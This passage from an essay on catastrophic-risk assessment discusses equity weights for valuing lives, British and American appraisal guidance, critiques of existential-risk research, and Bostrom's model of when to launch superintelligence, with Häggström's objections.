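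The argument for the lower values is respectable when people in a poor country have to pay for a safety measure themselves, but much weaker when a foreign company creates the danger. People who have to pay may prefer to spend the money on food or schools, and an analyst who used rich-country values would override their choice. But people in Dhaka are not choosing between groceries and protection from a virus designed by a foreign company's AI, so what they could afford to pay for protection is a poor guide to how much risk someone else may impose on them.

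Another objection is that *h* is a moral choice, so two honest analysts can get different answers. But leaving out weights is also a choice, because it sets *h* to zero. Analysts can avoid most of the difficulty by counting deaths directly. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* does something similar by valuing everyone equally, whatever their age or wealth, but it is still an aggregate-only assessment.

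### Official practice in Britain and the United States

British and American officials mostly avoid the problem at home by using one average value for everyone. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million regardless of the person's income, and the British figure for a prevented road death is about £2 million. For deaths, this has the same effect as setting *e* equal to *h*.

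For financial losses, however, the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, allows analysts to apply distributional weights with an *h* of 1.3. A pound lost by someone on half the average income then counts about 2.5 times as much as one lost by someone on the average income. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the equivalent guidance for regulations, let agencies use weights with an *h* of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately.

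In a global catastrophe, how an analysis counts foreigners probably matters more than either weight. Both governments' guidance focuses on their own residents. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so an analysis limited to them would credit Policy X with about 340,000 lives instead of 8 million, and Policy Y with none if all the deaths were abroad.

American officials have not always valued lives equally when counting deaths abroad. In its 2023 estimates of climate damage, the Environmental Protection Agency set the value of a life in proportion to each country's income and applied no distributional weights, as in the first row of the table.

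### Whose values an assessment uses

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that a small group has chosen the values behind most research on existential risk. They call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs: that humans should become or create something better than human, that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing (a form of utilitarianism), and that the far future usually matters most. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

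Values affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They also worry that people could use stakes this high to justify dangerous emergency measures. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to let a much wider public deliberate about policy.

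Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can still be correct. Their criticism applies more to Bostrom's broad definition than to a count of extinction alone, since people can oppose the death of everyone on Earth without wanting a post-human future. A defender of Ord could add that future generations can't take part in public deliberation, so even a process that included every living person would leave out most of those affected. But somebody has to speak for them, and a small group of researchers and wealthy donors has no obvious right to do so.

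Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, argues that researchers have neglected who causes a risk, who suffers from it, and who pays to reduce it. Jones's main example is climate change. The richest tenth of the world's people were responsible for 52% of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half for 7%, but poor countries are generally more vulnerable to the effects. Several well-known works on catastrophic risk nevertheless describe climate change as the sum of everyone's ordinary behaviour. According to Jones, even Liu and colleagues, who brought vulnerability and exposure into the field, do not mention these differences in responsibility.

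Jones considers this a practical mistake as well as an unfair one. Rich countries spent years asking everyone to cut emissions while offering poor countries too little help, and the resulting dispute has slowed climate agreements for three decades. Precautions can also harm people who did little to cause the danger. When governments encouraged using crops for fuel, food prices rose and poorer communities went hungry.

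The comparison with AI is imperfect because almost every country emits carbon, while companies in only a few countries build the most capable AI systems. A small number of governments could therefore agree on limits without first settling every question of fairness. Negotiating compensation might also delay an urgent agreement. These objections apply better to preventing a takeover than to preparing for epidemics or blackouts, where poor countries would have to share data, strengthen hospitals and protect their own grids. Jones presents the study of justice as an addition to work on accidents and malicious use.

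### Whether inequality itself adds to the danger

In *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, Jehn and colleagues argue that inequality makes catastrophes more likely. In their account, it destroys trust and information sharing, which makes it harder for people to act together. It also weakens democracies, which seem to invest more than other governments in preventing global catastrophes. Democracies, especially the more equal ones, lose fewer people in present-day disasters. Jehn and colleagues conclude that redistributing wealth is necessary to avoid the worst outcomes.

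If they are right, even an assessor who cares only about extinction has a reason to measure inequality. Kahn also found fewer deaths from ordinary disasters in democracies, which is at least consistent with their argument. But democracies with low inequality also tend to be rich and to have capable governments, either of which could explain the lower tolls. Low inequality doesn't guarantee caution either. Income in the Soviet Union was fairly equal, yet the country built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Concentrated wealth has also paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk. Cremer and Kemp list a $10 million donation from Elon Musk and nearly $200 million in grants on AI risk from Open Philanthropy, though they regard this dependence on a few donors as part of the problem.

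FJehn (2026) observes in *Who shapes global risk?* that a few powerful institutions create most human-made catastrophic hazards, and that they keep the profits while the public is exposed to the possible harms. This matters most for partial failures. The head of an AI company would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and so has a strong personal reason to prevent one, but might expect to survive an epidemic or a famine with little more than financial losses. An assessment that counts only extinction therefore ignores the disasters that those in charge have the least personal reason to prevent.

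### People who would die waiting

Precautions against AI also cause deaths if they delay a technology that would have saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because people will also die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom's 2013 argument centered on future generations, but the 2026 paper considers only people now alive and mostly reaches the opposite conclusion about haste.

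In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety to improve over time, and in many of them the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

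The best launch date differs from person to person. An old or very ill person may not survive a delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom argues that poor people also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier date. An exception is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that a person who has lived about 70 years gains little from living longer. On that view the young have the stronger claim, and the best date is considerably later. Bostrom rejects it, partly because old age would be far more attractive if people stayed healthy.

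Delaying superintelligence could outweigh the benefits of either policy. Policy X's 8 million expected lives saved equal 47 days of deaths from all causes, and Policy Y's 9.6 million equal 56 days. Delays of those lengths would cancel the policies' benefits if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived. If it prevented only 1% of deaths, either policy would be worth a delay of more than twelve years.

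Experts expect much smaller gains. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. At that difference, slow progress would take a little over eight years to cause as many additional deaths as Policy Y prevents. Most of these deaths would probably be in poor countries, which supports Bostrom's claim that delay can hurt the poor. But many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because weak health systems and poverty keep these diseases deadly. The experts also expected rapid AI progress to raise economic growth more in rich countries than in poor ones.

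Whether the poor gain from haste depends on who gets the benefits and who dies in a failure, and Bostrom's model treats everyone alike on both points. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a failure that kills 20% of people in rich countries and 60% in poor ones, and that success brings a treatment that adds 20 years of life. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Rich countries | Poor countries |
|---|---|---|
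| Years left without AI | 40 | 30 |
| Share who get the treatment after a success | 90% | 5% |
| Expected years left with AI | 55.4 | 29.1 |

People in rich countries gain about 15 years, while people in poor countries lose almost one. The poor would gain only if more than 10% of them got the treatment. Bostrom explicitly excludes from the paper questions about which countries and people would benefit most.

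The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead!*, he criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and ignoring what people want. He thinks most people would refuse to take even a small risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

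Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not endorse considering only existing people as his overall position, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. A majority vote on timing could also leave some people much worse off than others. Someone of 85 with heart failure has little chance of surviving a ten-year delay, and most voters would be much younger.
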